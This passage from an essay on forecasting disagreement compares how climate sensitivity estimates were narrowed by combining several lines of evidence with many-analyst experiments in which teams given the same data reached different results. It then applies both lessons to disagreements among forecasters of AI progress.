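Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at about 3 °C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, gave the same range in 2013. By then scientists had collected far more temperature records and built much more detailed climate models.

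There is only one Earth, and its recent history fits both high and low sensitivities. Burning coal and oil releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, but it also releases particles that reflect sunlight and cool it. Scientists know the first effect much better than the second. In a simplified form, the calculation from the temperature record is

sensitivity = 4 × warming so far / (greenhouse heating − cooling by particles − heat still entering the ocean)

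Doubling carbon dioxide adds roughly 4 watts of heating per square metre. Suppose the planet has warmed by 1 °C, greenhouse heating is 3.0 watts per square metre, and 0.7 watts per square metre is still going into the ocean. If the cooling from particles is 0.5 watts per square metre, the sensitivity is 4/1.8, or 2.2 °C. If it is 1.5, the sensitivity is 4/0.8, or 5.0 °C. Two scientists who disagree about particles can therefore explain the same warming and expect very different futures, much as A and B do. Another decade in which greenhouse gas and particle emissions rise together would do little to resolve their disagreement.

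Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) combined three kinds of evidence in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. The first is the record of warming since the nineteenth century. The second is what scientists know about individual processes, such as how clouds change as the air warms. The third comes from the distant past, including the last ice age, when the planet was much colder and the air held less carbon dioxide.

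Each line of evidence leaves a wide range of possible sensitivities, but the ranges differ. Sherwood and colleagues find that a sensitivity below 2 °C is hard to reconcile with any of the three lines. Cooling in the last ice age is strong evidence against values above 4.5 °C, which the recent temperature record does little to rule out.

The next table uses invented figures to show why the combination is so much more informative. Each figure compares how probable a line of evidence is if the sensitivity is low or high with how probable it is if the sensitivity has a middle value.

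| Evidence | Low (1.5 °C) | Middle (3 °C) | High (5 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds and other processes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recent warming | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ice-age cooling | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| All three, multiplied | 0.036 | 1 | 0.08 |

Someone who starts out thinking the three values equally likely would give the middle value a 45% probability after seeing only the recent warming, 67% after seeing only the ice-age evidence, and 90% after seeing all three pieces of evidence. People who started with quite different priors would also end up close together, because the combined likelihood ratios favor the middle value over the low one by 28 to 1 and over the high one by 12.5 to 1.

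Multiplying in this way is correct only if the lines of evidence are independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't also affect the others. Sherwood and colleagues put the sensitivity between 2.6 and 3.9 °C with 66% probability. When they tested the result against different priors and errors that are hard to quantify, the range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C. In 2021 the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0 °C. Its best estimate was 3 °C, the same as the Charney committee's in 1979, but its range was 1.5 °C wide, compared with the committee's 3 °C. The comparison of widths is rough, because the committee didn't define its range in the same way.

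The range narrowed because scientists had lines of evidence with different weaknesses and were willing to combine them. Better climate models didn't narrow it by themselves. The generation of models that the IPCC reviewed in 2021 had sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, wider than Charney's range. According to Sherwood and colleagues, individual scientists usually understand only one or a few of the lines of evidence fully, and each line depends on assumptions that nobody can prove.

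AI forecasters also have several lines of evidence, such as the historical record, experiments on small models and data from inside the laboratories, but so far these agree less well. Software progress looks much faster in the historical record than in the experiment that tried old and new recipes on both old and new text, partly because the two methods didn't measure quite the same thing. Climate scientists had this problem too, and had to convert their estimates to a common definition before combining them. AI forecasters would need to agree on which compute, training stages and tests to count.

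The comparison with climate fails on a more basic point. The physics that determines climate sensitivity is the same today as it was in the last ice age, so evidence from 20,000 years ago is still relevant, even though sensitivity can vary somewhat with the state of the climate. But the effect of compute on AI progress might change with the next training method, so evidence from image recognition in 2015 could be sound and still have little bearing on reasoning models in 2027. The lines of evidence about AI are probably also less independent, because many rely on the same few developers and benchmarks. Climate scientists also needed 41 years to get from Charney's range to Sherwood's.

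### Many teams with one dataset

In all these fields, people who disagree may have read different studies or learned from different experience. A few experiments remove that explanation by giving many teams the same data and the same question.

In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found statistically significant higher odds for dark-skinned players, and nine did not. The analysts' ratings of the quality of one another's work didn't explain the spread.

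In a larger experiment, the results varied even more in direction. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data from many countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as help for the unemployed. Some teams found a large negative effect, some a large positive one, and others little or none.

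Breznau and colleagues then tried to find out why the teams' results differed. They recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained. The 107 decisions listed in their 2021 preprint together accounted for at most 2.6% of the variation in effect size and 10% of the variation in the teams' conclusions. The team members' expertise, prior beliefs and attitudes explained even less.

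This last finding counts against bias as a general explanation for disagreement. Immigration is a politically charged subject, and if the researchers had mostly found what they wanted, their attitudes should have predicted their results. The finding also doesn't fit very well with the permissivist view that people differ because each applies a coherent prior. Many of the differences may come from combinations of small choices, such as which countries to include, how to measure support and which other factors to adjust for. No two statistical models in the experiment were the same, so it would be hard to work out the effect of each combination even with a complete list of the choices.

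Collecting more of the same data would not make such differences disappear. Suppose a team's estimate has a typical error of 2 points from chance in the data and another 2 points from the team's own choices. The combined error is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. With four times as much data, the error from chance falls to 1 point and the combined error to 2.2. With unlimited data, the combined error would still be 2. A reader can reduce the error from teams' choices by averaging over teams, or the teams can agree in advance on what they are estimating. Averaging only reduces errors that differ between teams, so it wouldn't correct a flaw in the survey.

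Forecaster A should be more willing to give up this kind of disagreement than one about priors. If A's estimate is high because of an arbitrary choice about which models to leave out, A has no more reason to trust it than B has to trust an estimate based on the opposite choice. The same applies to the statistical choices that can more than halve METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

The red-card and immigration experiments probably understate how far AI forecasters could differ, because they concern effects in existing data. A forecaster has to make all the same choices about past data, and then choose an equation to extend into conditions the data don't cover. But the teams in these experiments worked separately, whereas AI forecasters read and criticize one another's methods, which may lead them to drop some arbitrary choices. Someone could measure the effect of analysts' choices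 by giving 30 teams a fixed copy of Epoch AI's database and asking each to forecast the index for a year of normal compute growth and a year of halved growth. If the teams agreed about normal growth but differed widely about halved growth, the spread would show how much of the disagreement between A and B can arise from those choices alone.
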